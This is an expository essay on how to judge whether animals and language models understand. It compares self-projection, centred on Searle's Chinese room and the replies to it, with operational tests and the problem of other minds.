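# Judging whether unfamiliar minds understand: imagining oneself in their place versus testing what they do

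## The question and two ways of answering it

People routinely attribute understanding to one another and, more hesitantly, to animals. Some now also attribute it to large language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to answer users. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about what justifies attributing understanding in any of these cases. Two methods recur in their arguments. One is to imagine being the entity and ask whether one would then understand. The other is to give the entity a task and judge by the result.

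Suppose a neighbour reads a notice that the water will be shut off at noon, and fills a kettle at eleven. A chimpanzee watches a keeper hide a banana under one of two buckets and, once the keeper has gone, turns over the right bucket. A language model receives the text of the notice and advises its user to fill a kettle. All three responses fit the situation, but what would justify saying that any of them understands it?

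*Understanding* has no rigorous definition that everyone accepts, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out before turning to one candidate, from Mitchell and Krakauer (2023). They take understanding to be causal knowledge about concepts, where a concept is an internal model of something in the world or of oneself. On that account, the neighbour understands the notice if she has some internal model of taps and water mains from which it follows that a full kettle will be useful. An observer cannot see that model and has to infer understanding from a kettle or a line of text. Whether language models understand is open enough that *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), gives a section each to the sceptical case and the replies to it.

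### The problem of other minds

The difficulty arises even with a neighbour. Philosophers call it the problem of other minds, the question of what justifies anyone in believing that others have mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* traces the problem partly to an asymmetry. A person mostly knows her own thoughts without inferring them from evidence, but she knows other people's thoughts only through what they do and say. Better instruments would not remove the asymmetry. A. J. Ayer judged even telepathy "no better than the telephone", because if I came to share your experience, I would be having an experience of my own and would know yours no more directly than before.

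The radical doubt about other minds is that everyone else might be an automaton. Hardly anyone believes this, and the doubt applies equally to the neighbour, the chimpanzee and the language model. There is also an everyday doubt about what a particular person is thinking. Doubt about the chimpanzee or the language model fits neither description well, because someone can be quite sure that the neighbour understands and still wonder whether the model does. An answer to the radical sceptic would therefore also have to tell us how far beyond human beings we may extend the belief in other minds.

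The traditional answer is the argument from analogy. John Stuart Mill gave a well-known statement of it in 1865. Its steps are roughly as follows.

1. In my own case I know that having a body of this kind is a precondition of having feelings, and that my feelings cause certain acts and outward signs.
2. Other people have bodies like mine.
3. Other people show the same acts and outward signs.
4. So other people probably have sensations and thoughts too.

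The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Solipsism and the Problem of Other Minds* describes the inference as a sequence of three terms. I fail to solve a problem, I feel frustrated, and I act in a certain way. When someone else fails to solve a problem and acts that way, I observe the first and last terms and infer the frustration between them.

The best-known objection is that the argument generalises from a single case. A person who has opened one box and found a coin in it has little reason to think that every similar box holds a coin. Ayer replied that each of us has observed the link between mental state and behaviour countless times, in many settings. This seems to help less than he hoped, because all those observations come from one subject, and the question is whether other subjects are like that one.

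Alec Hyslop, a later defender of the argument, made a better case for it. He held that a single case can be enough if it reveals a causal link, because like causes have like effects. If physical states of my body cause my mental states, then similar physical states in the neighbour should cause similar mental states in her. He warned that like effects need not have like causes, so behaviour that matches mine might have a purely physical cause.

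Hyslop's warning matters a good deal when the argument is applied beyond humans. The neighbour satisfies both of Mill's grounds, body and behaviour. The chimpanzee has a body and brain broadly like a human's, and some of the behaviour. The language model has nothing like the body, and its only outward sign is text, often in a very human form. An argument from that text to understanding therefore infers like causes from like effects, which Hyslop ruled out. Mill's argument, in its most defensible form, thus gives little reason to think either that the model understands or that it doesn't.

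Critics have raised two further objections. One is that nobody could check the conclusion, even in principle. Hyslop and Frank Jackson answered that nobody could refute it either, and that it is not obvious why checkability should matter. The other objection, from Norman Malcolm, is more fundamental because it attacks the first step. If I learn what "pain" means only from my own case, then "pain" means *my* pain, and it is unclear what I could mean by ascribing it to anyone else. Malcolm was following Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that people learn mental words in public, by applying them to living human beings and to whatever behaves like them. On this view, we do not infer a hidden middle term, since behaving in certain ways is part of being angry. The hard question about an unfamiliar mind is then how closely it must resemble a human being for such words to apply.

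Many philosophers now prefer an argument from best explanation. On this approach, other people's mental states are like electrons. Nobody observes them, but believing in them is reasonable because they explain what we do observe better than any rival hypothesis. Robert Pargetter saw it as an advantage that the argument need not start from one's own case, so it can support belief in minds that behave, think or feel quite differently from ours. Andrew Melnyk disagreed, arguing that gross behaviour is too little evidence for another mind unless one adds what one knows from one's own case. Much of the later dispute about machines and animals is about this same question of how far one must rely on one's own case.

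### Imagining oneself in its place, and setting a test

*Self-projection* is the practice of judging another entity by imagining oneself in its place. The judge imagines doing what the entity does, introspects to find whether they would understand in that situation, and applies the verdict to the entity. The most famous example is John Searle's Chinese room, in which he imagines following a computer program for answering questions in Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* attributes to him the general method of testing a theory about what produces understanding by imagining what it would be like to do what the theory calls for.

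Self-projection closely resembles the argument from analogy but demands more. Mill's reasoner relies on feelings he has had, while someone who projects himself into a machine or a bat relies on a report about a situation he has never been in and perhaps could not be in. *Introspection* is a subject's way of learning about its own mental states from the first-person view, and here the term always refers to the judge's own introspection. Whether a machine can introspect is a separate question.

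An *operational test* is a publicly specified procedure whose observable result decides the attribution, or counts as evidence for it. The usual example for machines is Alan Turing's imitation game, a text conversation in which an interrogator must tell a machine from a human. The word "operational" comes from physics. Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist, reached pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him. The existing gauges broke down, so he had to devise new ways to measure pressure. He had also been struck by Einstein's demonstration that calling two distant events simultaneous has no fixed meaning until someone specifies how to judge it.

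Bridgman (1927) drew a general rule from this in *The Logic of Modern Physics*: "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". His main example was length. To find the length of a house, one lays a measuring rod end to end along it and counts. To measure a moving street car, one can climb aboard with the rod. Something too fast to board requires a different procedure, and Bridgman concluded that a different procedure strictly means a different concept, which ought to have its own name. As a practical convenience, he allowed physicists to keep the old name where the procedures overlap and agree.

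A chimpanzee cannot take part in a typed conversation, and a language model on its own cannot turn over a bucket. If each gets a test suited to it, Bridgman's rule has the awkward result that the tests concern two different concepts that share the word "understanding". Researchers could give both tests to people and check whether the results agree, but agreement would not show that the tests measure the same thing in a chimpanzee and in a machine.

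Psychologists adopted the idea more eagerly than physicists did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), behaviourists used it to attack colleagues who treated introspection as the main source of psychological knowledge. They valued operations for being public. Bridgman, the physicist who gave operational testing its name, disagreed. In a 1939 talk he insisted that the checking and judging that make up a scientist's understanding are "as private as my toothache", and that nobody else could do them for him. So he thought operational testing, like self-projection, ultimately relied on somebody's first-person view.

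### Defining understanding, or finding evidence of it

Any criterion for understanding can be read in two ways. On the *defining* reading, to meet the criterion is to understand. On the *evidential* reading, meeting it is evidence of understanding, which other evidence may outweigh. People who argue about tests often slip from one reading to the other, though the two have very different consequences.

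Edward Tolman, a psychologist at Berkeley, measured a rat's hunger by the time since its last feeding. A sick rat might refuse food even after a day without eating. That rat is still hungry if time since feeding *defines* hunger, but if the time is only an indicator of hunger, the indicator is wrong in this case. Tolman did not deny that hunger is a feeling. He only needed something he could measure that went along with it.

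The philosopher Donald Gillies made the general point that once a measurement defines a concept, asking whether the measurement is valid is pointless, because it is valid by convention. By the 1950s, psychologists who still used operational definitions had mostly moved to the evidential reading. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they treated such definitions as provisional and used several at once to see whether the results converged.

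Self-projection can also be treated as evidence of understanding or as its definition, though writers notice this choice less often. If it is evidence, then my finding no understanding when I imagine myself in the machine's place is some evidence that the machine doesn't understand, and its weight depends on how well I can imagine that place. If it is the definition, nothing understands unless a human judge who imagined being in its place would find understanding there. A sufficiently alien mind would then be ruled out before anyone had examined it.

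The evidential reading also allows for the distinction cognitive scientists draw between performance and competence. A student can pass an exam by copying her neighbour's answers without knowing the material, or know the material but panic and fail. Neither description would make sense if knowing the material simply meant passing the exam. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define *performance* as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and *competence* as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They avoid the word "knowledge" because a critic might object that only humans have knowledge in the relevant sense. They think researchers who study language models suspect that good scores hide a lack of competence, but seldom ask whether a competent system scored poorly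 because something else interfered.

Millière and Rathkopf connect this lopsided habit with two biases. *Anthropomorphism* is attributing human traits to a non-human entity without sufficient evidence. *Anthropocentrism* is using the human case as the standard for a mental capacity without justifying that standard, which can lead a judge to dismiss a real capacity because it works differently from ours. Both are defined by a lack of justification, so someone with good evidence can say that a chimpanzee understands where the food is without being anthropomorphic. Comparing a machine with people also need not be anthropocentric if there is a reason to expect the comparison to be informative.

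The biases lead towards opposite verdicts, but guarding against one does not protect a judge from the other. Warnings about anthropomorphism are more familiar. A 2023 editorial in *Nature Reviews Physics*, for instance, recommended editing anthropomorphic language out of papers on AI. A researcher who follows that advice may still conclude, without enough evidence, that a model lacks some capacity altogether because it failed one human exam. Self-projection can lead to both errors, since a judge may attribute his own experience to a system that has none, or deny that a system understands because it does not understand as he does. Tests designed for people can also mislead in both ways.

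### Understanding and consciousness

To be conscious is to have experiences, so that there is something it is like to be in one's state. People disagree about whether understanding requires consciousness. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) separates functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied and experiential understanding that humans have. The paper denies that language models have human-like understanding or consciousness, but accepts that they have rich internal representations and a good deal of abstraction. Under this distinction, the model that recommends filling a kettle might functionally understand the notice without having any experiences.

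Searle would not accept the division. In his later work he tied understanding closely to consciousness and to intentionality, the property of being about something that mental states have. By 2010 he was presenting the Chinese room as an argument about consciousness and intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that his original 1980 argument does not directly support that restatement. Someone who rejects the tie can hold that running a program might produce understanding without consciousness, and also that a robot might have beliefs and desires and be about as conscious as a dog, yet understand no language.

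The choice of method depends partly on what understanding is. If it is, or essentially involves, a conscious experience, then introspection is the right kind of method, though it may be unreliable when the judge is imagining another mind's experience. If understanding is a capacity to use information well, even a judge who introspects perfectly could be examining the wrong thing.

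## Imagining oneself as the machine: Searle's Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980), a philosopher at Berkeley, proposed testing a theory of mind by asking what it would be like if your own mind worked on the principles that, according to the theory, govern all minds. He applied this test to what he called *strong AI*, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things and that the program also explains how people understand them. He had no objection to *weak AI*, the use of computers as tools for framing and testing hypotheses about the mind.

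Searle took his example from Roger Schank's group at Yale, which had written programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or tipping. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, most readers would say no, although the story doesn't mention it. If he is pleased with the hamburger and leaves a generous tip, they would say yes. Schank's programs could give the same answers because the programmers had supplied a "script", a body of information about what usually happens in restaurants. Searle chose this work because he knew it best, but he thought his argument would apply to any program that simulates human thought.

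Schank's claim was more qualified than strong AI. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he explained in 1978 that by "understand" he meant that his program, SAM, could build a linked causal chain representing the events of a story. By 2015 he denied that any computer understands what people tell it. Searle was arguing against the bolder claim, which he found in the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, that computers understand in exactly the sense that humans do. He did not accuse Schank of believing in strong AI.

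### The room

Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, and is not even confident that he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese writing or meaningless squiggles. People outside give him a large batch of Chinese symbols, then a second batch with English rules for matching its symbols to those in the first. Finally they give him a small third batch, with more English rules for choosing which symbols to hand back. He can follow all these rules by looking only at the shapes of the symbols. He doesn't know that the people outside call the three batches the script, the story and the questions, the rules the program, and the symbols he returns his answers.

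The same people also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. After some practice, his Chinese answers are as good as his English ones, and no one reading them could tell that he knows no Chinese. Including English lets Searle compare a case in which he plainly understands with one in which he doesn't, so he needn't rely on a vague feeling of being lost.

The idea of a person doing a computer's work predates Searle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turing wrote a chess program in the 1940s for a "paper machine", a person who follows written instructions and need not know that they relate to chess. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium for four hours, passing binary numbers to their neighbours. They learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The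 protagonist concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking. Searle reached a similar conclusion, but he made it into an argument against a specific thesis.

### From the person to the computer

A program's *implementer* is whatever carries out its steps, whether a processor or a person with a rulebook. The argument goes roughly as follows, where "I" means anyone who imagines being the implementer in the room.

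1. If strong AI is true, there is a program such that anything that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. I could run that program by hand.
3. While running it, I would understand no Chinese.
4. A computer running the same program has nothing relevant to understanding Chinese that I lack.
5. So the computer doesn't come to understand Chinese by running the program, and strong AI is false.

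Step 3 is the *introspective premise*. I reach it by imagining the situation and noticing that I would understand nothing. Step 4, the *transfer premise*, applies the same conclusion to the machine. Searle writes that "the computer has nothing more than I have" in the case where he understands nothing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a shorter version of the argument without the transfer premise. If strong AI means that anything that runs the program understands, then a single runner who doesn't understand is enough to refute it. This is valid, but it leaves unclear whether the person runs the program alone or together with the rulebook and the paper. Schank's 1978 paper was also inconsistent, crediting the computer with understanding in its title and the program in its text. Searle's argument refutes the claim that whoever follows the rules will come to understand Chinese,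 but few of his critics wanted to defend that claim. He needs the transfer premise to reach a conclusion about the machine.

Searle's conclusion does not rule out machines that understand, since he thought that brains are machines and that they think. He also admitted that he had not proved that programs play no part in human understanding. But he thought nobody had given the slightest reason to believe they do, since in the Chinese case he has everything a programmer could give him and it does not help him understand Chinese.

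A few critics have objected to the steps before the transfer. Jerry Fodor, one of the philosophers who developed the computational theory of mind, came to deny that Searle could run the program. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held in 1991 that a symbol must be the immediate cause of its effect, with no person in between. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate criticism he had met. A difficulty with Fodor's view is that it implies the wartime clerks for whom Turing wrote instructions, whose job title was "computer", were not running programs either.

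According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Larry Hauser objected that Searle moves from its seeming obvious to him that he understands nothing to his really understanding nothing. People who understand a language normally know that they do, but perhaps not always. This is a fair point about introspection in general, but I don't think it weakens Searle's premise much, because the premise can be supported without introspection. If someone passed the man a note in English asking what the Chinese story was about, he would have no idea. If he saw the Chinese word for hamburger on a menu, he wouldn't be able to order one. If there is any understanding behind the Chinese answers, the English speaker can't use it for any purpose of his own, which makes it doubtful that the understanding is his at all.

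### The systems reply and the memorised room

That doubt leads to the most common objection, which Searle called the systems reply. It holds that the man is only one part of what answers the questions, along with the ledger of rules, the scratch paper, and the stock of Chinese symbols. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Georges Rey compared the man to a computer's central processing unit, the component that carries out instructions. Defenders of the reply can therefore accept that the man doesn't understand Chinese and still hold that the whole system does. They reject the transfer premise as it stands because a computer has a stored program and a memory, which the man by himself lacks.

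Searle answered by supposing that the man memorises the rules and the symbols and does all the calculations in his head. He can even leave the room and work outdoors. The whole system is now inside him, and he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that the system can't understand it either, because the system is just a part of him. He was slightly embarrassed to have to give this answer, because he thought only an ideology could make it plausible that a man who doesn't understand Chinese might understand it in conjunction with some bits of paper.

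The memorising move has some merit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it with a later argument about Otto, a man with memory loss who keeps a notebook. If Otto can regain an ability by storing information outside his head, Searle should be able to gain whatever abilities the room has by memorising its information. Since he still doesn't understand Chinese, it seems that the room never understood it either.

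Searle first reasoned from a part (the man) to the whole (the room), but once the man has memorised the rulebook, Searle is reasoning from the whole man to a part of him. Jack Copeland, whose objections the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, rejected both inferences. If the individual workers in a simulation don't understand Chinese, it doesn't follow that the simulation as a whole doesn't. And part of a person can do something the person can't, as when modules in our brains solve the tensor equations needed to catch a cricket ball.

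The cricket example isn't an undisputed case of understanding in part of a brain, because Searle would say that the module calculates without understanding any mathematics. But Copeland's objection doesn't need such a case. He argues only that the system's being part of a man who doesn't understand Chinese is no reason, by itself, to conclude that the system doesn't understand it.

John Haugeland's objection concerns the rule Searle began with, which tells us to imagine our own minds working according to the theory's principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Haugeland complained that Searle asks what it would be like to implement, consciously and in his own mind, the operations that are supposed to produce *another* mind. In the room, Searle's own mind works as it always did. He reads English and follows instructions, and he carries out the Chinese program as he might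 do long division.

To apply the rule as Searle stated it, I would have to imagine that my thoughts *are* the running of the Chinese program, with no English speaker looking on. That would be like understanding Chinese if strong AI is true, and perhaps like nothing at all if it is false. I cannot find out which by imagining it, because I would first have to decide what mental state, if any, running the program produces.

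The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports a related point by Margaret Boden about levels of description. A person's brain enables her to understand English but does not itself understand it. If we look for understanding in the component that does the processing, we are looking at the wrong level. Searle's story encourages this mistake by putting a conscious agent, whose point of view we naturally take, where a computer has only a processor.

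Daniel Dennett made the same objection in The New York Review of Books. He argued that the larger system itself has the new powers, that nobody claims it gives them to the man, and that Searle was making a category mistake. Searle had already ridiculed Dennett's remark that he understands English and his brain doesn't, comparing it to saying that he digests pizza and his stomach doesn't.

The joke has some force, since it is natural to say that a stomach digests. But Searle's argument depends on the premise that a whole must lack whatever its working part lacks, and digestion does not support this, since a stomach digests a pizza although no single cell in its lining does. Paul and Patricia Churchland, two philosophers who otherwise agreed with Searle about the room, made the same point about brains in a line quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: "no neuron in my brain understands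 English, although my whole brain does".

Searle's stronger reply was to ask what reason there is to believe that some part of him understands Chinese. As far as he could see, the only reason is that a program produces the right answers. He and his opponents disagree about whether that is enough. If it were, he added, his stomach might have to count as a mind too, since at some level of description it takes in what could be called information, processes it, and produces an output.

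Critics have an answer to Searle's point about the stomach. He later suggested that even a wall could count as running a program. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chalmers, Block and Haugeland replied that being able to read a pattern into a thing is not enough, and that the thing *would* also have to go through the right steps if the input were different. A stomach would not have answered a different question about the hamburger. The charge of begging the question is harder to answer, and I think Searle is right that the systems reply gives no independent reason to believe that the room understands. But he set out to prove that running a program is not enough for understanding. His opponents can resist that proof without showing that the room understands, so long as his premises leave the question open.

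### A second mind in the same head

Several critics found it odd to credit a man and some paper with understanding, and proposed a different candidate. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, did so within months of the argument's appearance. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), he called the man who memorises the rules Mr. Hyde, and the process the man carries out in his head Dr. Jekyll. Everyone will agree that Mr. Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy argued that Dr. Jekyll does, provided the process meets certain other conditions for understanding.

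Philosophers now call this the *virtual-mind reply*. It holds that a running program may create an agent distinct from both the man who carries it out and the whole system of man, rules and paper. Characters in computer games are a familiar but much simpler model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a game with a clever character who understands Chinese and a stupid one who speaks only English, where the same console runs both characters without being clever and stupid itself.

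David Cole, who also wrote the encyclopedia's entry on the Chinese room, developed the reply most fully. He began by noticing how little conversation Searle describes. Schank's programs could answer a few questions about what somebody did in a restaurant, but Searle wanted his conclusion to cover any program, including one that could converse competently on any topic. If the people outside the room ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers will not give Searle's height or breakfast. His memories, beliefs and personality play no part in producing them, apart, Cole says, from his industriousness. So if someone understands the Chinese questions, it is not Searle, and we should expect him not to understand them.

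Cole's other example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates to 1991, is meant to show that the one who understands is not the whole system either. Suppose the program answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The answers in each language express different memories and opinions, and include a denial that the speaker knows the other language. Judging by the behaviour, one character knows Chinese but not Korean and another knows Korean but not Chinese, so they can't be the same individual. They can't both be identical with the one system that produces all the answers, because then they would be identical with each other.

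This argument works only if there are minds behind the two sets of answers. Someone who agrees with Searle will say that the answers belong to two fictional characters, like dialogue in a novel, and that no one understands anything. Cole explicitly states his conclusion about the operator as a conditional: if running the program creates understanding of Chinese, the understanding belongs to someone other than the operator. This is much weaker than saying that running the program does create understanding.

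Searle's critics may need only the weak claim that the system could understand even if its operator doesn't. In 1989 the philosopher Tim Maudlin observed that Searle had done nothing to rule out "simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities", or separate minds existing at the same time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his view that Searle never adequately answered this point. Chalmers similarly described the operator as a "demon" who is only a causal go-between, so we can't learn anything about the system from his states of consciousness.

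Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, defended Searle on this issue. He thought that the argument looked valid and that it certainly worked against the systems reply. He took the question to be whether the program itself can be said to understand, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he seems to follow Searle in connecting understanding with consciousness. That connection makes the virtual-mind reply harder to accept, because the reply then implies that Searle's head could contain a second subject of experience of which he is unaware. Harnad scornfully dismissed such moves as heroic metaphysics.

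The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose objected by imagining the room expanded to the size of India, with Indians doing all the processing. He found it very implausible that some disembodied understanding should attach to people carrying out an algorithm without affecting their own consciousness. That does sound implausible, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an older thought experiment of Cole's that weakens one's confidence in the reaction. Cole imagined that each of his neurons is conscious and fully aware of squirting neurotransmitters at its neighbours. Such neurons would find it incredible that their joint activity produced someone who understands English. Even if they all thought in Chinese, it would not follow that he did. So a component's sense of what is plausible seems a poor guide to the nature of the whole it belongs to.

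Harnad and Penrose have given reasons to think a second mind unlikely, but neither reason comes from the introspection of the man in the room. Searle had presented the man's ignorance of Chinese as settling the matter.

### Robots, water pipes and Leibniz's mill

Other critics accept that the original room contains no understanding but ask whether a modified one could. According to the *robot reply*, the computer doesn't understand because it has no contact with the world. Most of us know what a hamburger is because we have seen or eaten one, or talked with people who have. A computer in a robot body with a camera and arms might learn as a child does and come to attach meanings to its symbols.

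Searle pointed out that anyone who thinks the robot needs causal relations with the world has given up the idea that understanding is solely a matter of manipulating formal symbols. That seems right, and it succeeds against strong AI as he defined it. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from a camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors in the robot's arms and legs. He doesn't know either of these things, and just has more symbols to match than before.

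Before he denied that Searle could run the program, Fodor responded that a little man in the robot's head is obviously the wrong sort of causal link. It doesn't follow that no link would be the right sort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds an example in which the giant robot smashes much of Tokyo while Searle, oblivious, works through his notebooks. No one would hold him guilty of homicide, because he is not the agent who did it. If the robot has beliefs about Tokyo, there is no more reason to expect Searle to share them than to share the guilt. So putting him in the robot's head is no better a test of its mind than putting him in the room.

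The *brain-simulator reply* changes the program instead. The new program simulates, synapse by synapse, the firing of the neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain while she understands a story and answers questions about it. According to the reply, a machine running this program would surely understand. Searle thought this an odd thing for a believer in strong AI to say, since the attraction of the position had been that one could study the mind without studying the brain. He also changed the scene so that the man now operates a set of water pipes, with a connection for every synapse. The man looks up each Chinese symbol in his rulebook and turns the corresponding valves on and off, and eventually the Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle wrote that the man doesn't understand Chinese, "and neither do the water pipes".

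Searle still imagines himself in the man's place and concludes that the man doesn't understand Chinese. This doesn't show that the pipes don't understand, because nobody has introspected on their behalf. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, the verdict no longer depends simply on Searle's finding that he himself wouldn't understand. The man only helps operate the plumbing, and we rely on an intuition that waterworks don't understand things.

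Searle responded to the suggestion that the man and the pipes understand together by imagining that the man internalises the structure of the pipes and does all the "neuron firings" in his imagination. The man can then report on his own case again. But he is still an implementer, and Haugeland's objection applies to him just as it did to the man who memorised the rulebook.

The intuition about the pipes is much older than computers. In the *Monadology*, Gottfried Leibniz imagined a machine built to think, feel and perceive, enlarged until one could walk into it as into a mill. Inside, he wrote, one would find only "parts which work one upon another" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), and nothing that explains a perception. He concluded that perception must belong to a simple substance, not to a machine.

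Leibniz's visitor inspects the machinery as an outside observer and can't see how it could produce a perception. He makes no claim about what he would experience as the mill or one of its parts. Searle's operator, by contrast, says that he himself doesn't understand. The pipe scene starts with an operator but shifts, with little warning, to a visitor's judgment.

Searle has particular reason to be wary of this, because Leibniz's visitor would reach the same verdict about a brain. Walking between enlarged neurons, the visitor would see, at best, squirts of neurotransmitter, and nothing that looked like understanding Chinese. Since Searle believed that brains do produce understanding, he can't treat the failure to see understanding in a mechanism as good evidence that the mechanism has none. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on AI, similarly objected that one could turn the argument around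 to show that human brains don't understand, since neurotransmitter concentrations are in themselves as meaningless as Chinese symbols are to the man in the room.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another variation, with a different Otto, that combines the operator with a brain. A disease disables one of Otto's neurons, and surgeons fit an artificial replacement that Searle controls by radio from his room. When neighbouring neurons stimulate the replacement, a light goes on in the room. Searle consults his program and works some switches, and the device releases its neurotransmitters as the old neuron would have. The rest of Otto's nervous system carries on as before. Then the disease spreads, and Searle takes over more and more neurons.

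At the start, Searle's ignorance of what Otto is talking about plainly has no bearing on whether Otto understands it. By the end, Searle is running the whole brain, which is close to the case of the pipes. If his ignorance becomes relevant along the way, it is hard to say at which neuron, or why. Nothing in the story rules out that Otto's understanding fades as more neurons are replaced, but Searle couldn't report the fading, because he experiences only lights and switches throughout.

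### Speed and scale

Dennett called the Chinese room an "intuition pump", a phrase he coined while discussing it with Douglas Hofstadter. He complained that the story provokes a strong reaction in readers without giving them much reason to trust it. One reason for distrust is that a person with a rulebook would be extremely slow. Dennett argued that intelligence requires speed, because a creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to respond is not intelligent in practice, however complex it may be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with Maudlin's view that extreme slowness does not rule out thinking or consciousness. It adds that if we met aliens who processed information a thousand times faster than we do, we would not conclude that we had never understood our own languages.

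I find Maudlin's side more persuasive, at least about understanding, which was Searle's topic. But slowness may stop us from recognising understanding, even if it doesn't affect whether understanding is present. The Churchlands' *luminous room* illustrates how. According to Maxwell's theory, light consists of electromagnetic waves. A doubter waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and declares the theory refuted. In Steven Pinker's explanation, the doubter has slowed the waves to a range in which people no longer see them as light. Pinker thought Searle had similarly slowed a mind's computations to a range in which we no longer think of them as understanding. Both the example and Pinker's explanation appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of intuition.

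The analogy is a good warning, but it can't show that Searle's intuition is wrong. We know the doubter in the dark room is mistaken because physicists have a well-tested theory of light, which predicts what waving a magnet should produce and explains why nobody can see it. We have no comparable theory of understanding that predicts a room full of paper would understand anything. The Churchlands themselves agreed with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, and blamed its computational strategy, which they thought was unlike a brain's.

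The luminous room doesn't challenge the introspective premise either. If the man could follow his rules at the speed of an electronic computer, he would presumably still be unable to say what the Chinese word for hamburger means. But the luminous room does make our impression of everything around him less secure. We picture one clerk, a ledger and some slips of paper, which is a reasonable picture of Schank's restaurant program but a poor one of a system that could discuss anything with anyone. Kurzweil suggested that a room able to simulate a Chinese speaker's brain might need a hundred trillion people. I have no clear intuition about what such a crowd could understand, and I doubt that anyone else's intuition deserves much weight.

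### Which step carries the argument

If intuition about the whole room is so shaky, Searle needs another basis for the transfer premise, and he offered one in 1984. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his argument as follows. Programs are purely formal, or *syntactic*, in that they operate on symbols according to shape. Human minds have contents, or *semantics*, in that their states mean something. Syntax is neither the same as semantics nor enough to produce it. Therefore programs by themselves are not enough for minds. If this is right, running the program could not give a computer any understanding that the man lacks, and the transfer premise holds.

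But Searle uses the Chinese room to support the claim that syntax can't produce semantics, so using that claim to repair the argument would be circular.

Searle's claim that syntax is not enough for meaning has some appeal even without the thought experiment. Logicians set up a formal language by giving rules for its symbols, which mean nothing until somebody interprets them. Critics including Cole, Boden, Dennett and Chalmers reply that this is true of symbols on a page, but that a running computer is a physical system whose states cause one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives Chalmers's parody of the argument: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake.

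Searle had anticipated something like this in 1980. The same program can run on electronic circuits, on water pipes, or on Joseph Weizenbaum's computer made of toilet paper and small stones. Any special causal powers that one of these materials has will be missing from another, so the program can't be what supplies them. He argued that the program itself contributes only the power to produce the next step when the machine is running. Following the same steps with different materials need not give the same result, just as following a cake recipe with sand and gravel doesn't produce a cake. This seems to me a better argument than the memorised rulebook.

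Still, it assumes that understanding is like crumbliness in depending on the ingredients. Dennett thought that it depends on organisation, on which states of a thing lead to which others under which conditions. To program an object is to reorganise it in just this way, and he held that programming is therefore "precisely what could give something a mind", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him. (He also thought it unlikely, as a matter of fact, that the right programs could run on anything except organic human brains.)

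The man in the room would truthfully report that he understands nothing whether Dennett or Searle is right, so his report is not evidence for one side over the other. If Dennett is right, running the program creates someone who understands Chinese, but the man with the rulebook still sees only squiggles, as he would if Searle is right and there is no one else there. His report does count against the claim that anyone who carries out the program will personally come to understand Chinese.

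The introspective premise can therefore be true and still leave the main question open. The argument depends on the transfer premise, which introspection from the implementer's position does not support. To support it, one has to argue about what programs can and cannot cause, or fall back on the feeling that a clerk and a heap of paper could never add up to somebody who understands.

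## Whether understanding is a feeling or an ability

Searle's report from inside the room is useful only if a person can tell by introspection whether he understands. The *other-minds reply*, one of the objections he addressed in 1980, doesn't rely on introspection. According to this reply, we know that other people understand Chinese only from their behaviour. A computer could in principle pass the same behavioural tests, so anyone who attributes understanding to people on that basis must attribute it to the computer too.

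Searle thought this deserved only a short answer. He said the issue is what he attributes to other people when he says they have mental states, not how he knows they have them. He argued that it can't be just computation and its output, because those can occur without the mental state. He added that it is no use to "feign anesthesia", or pretend not to notice that one has a mind. Psychologists, he said, must assume that minds exist and can be known, just as physicists must assume the same of physical objects.

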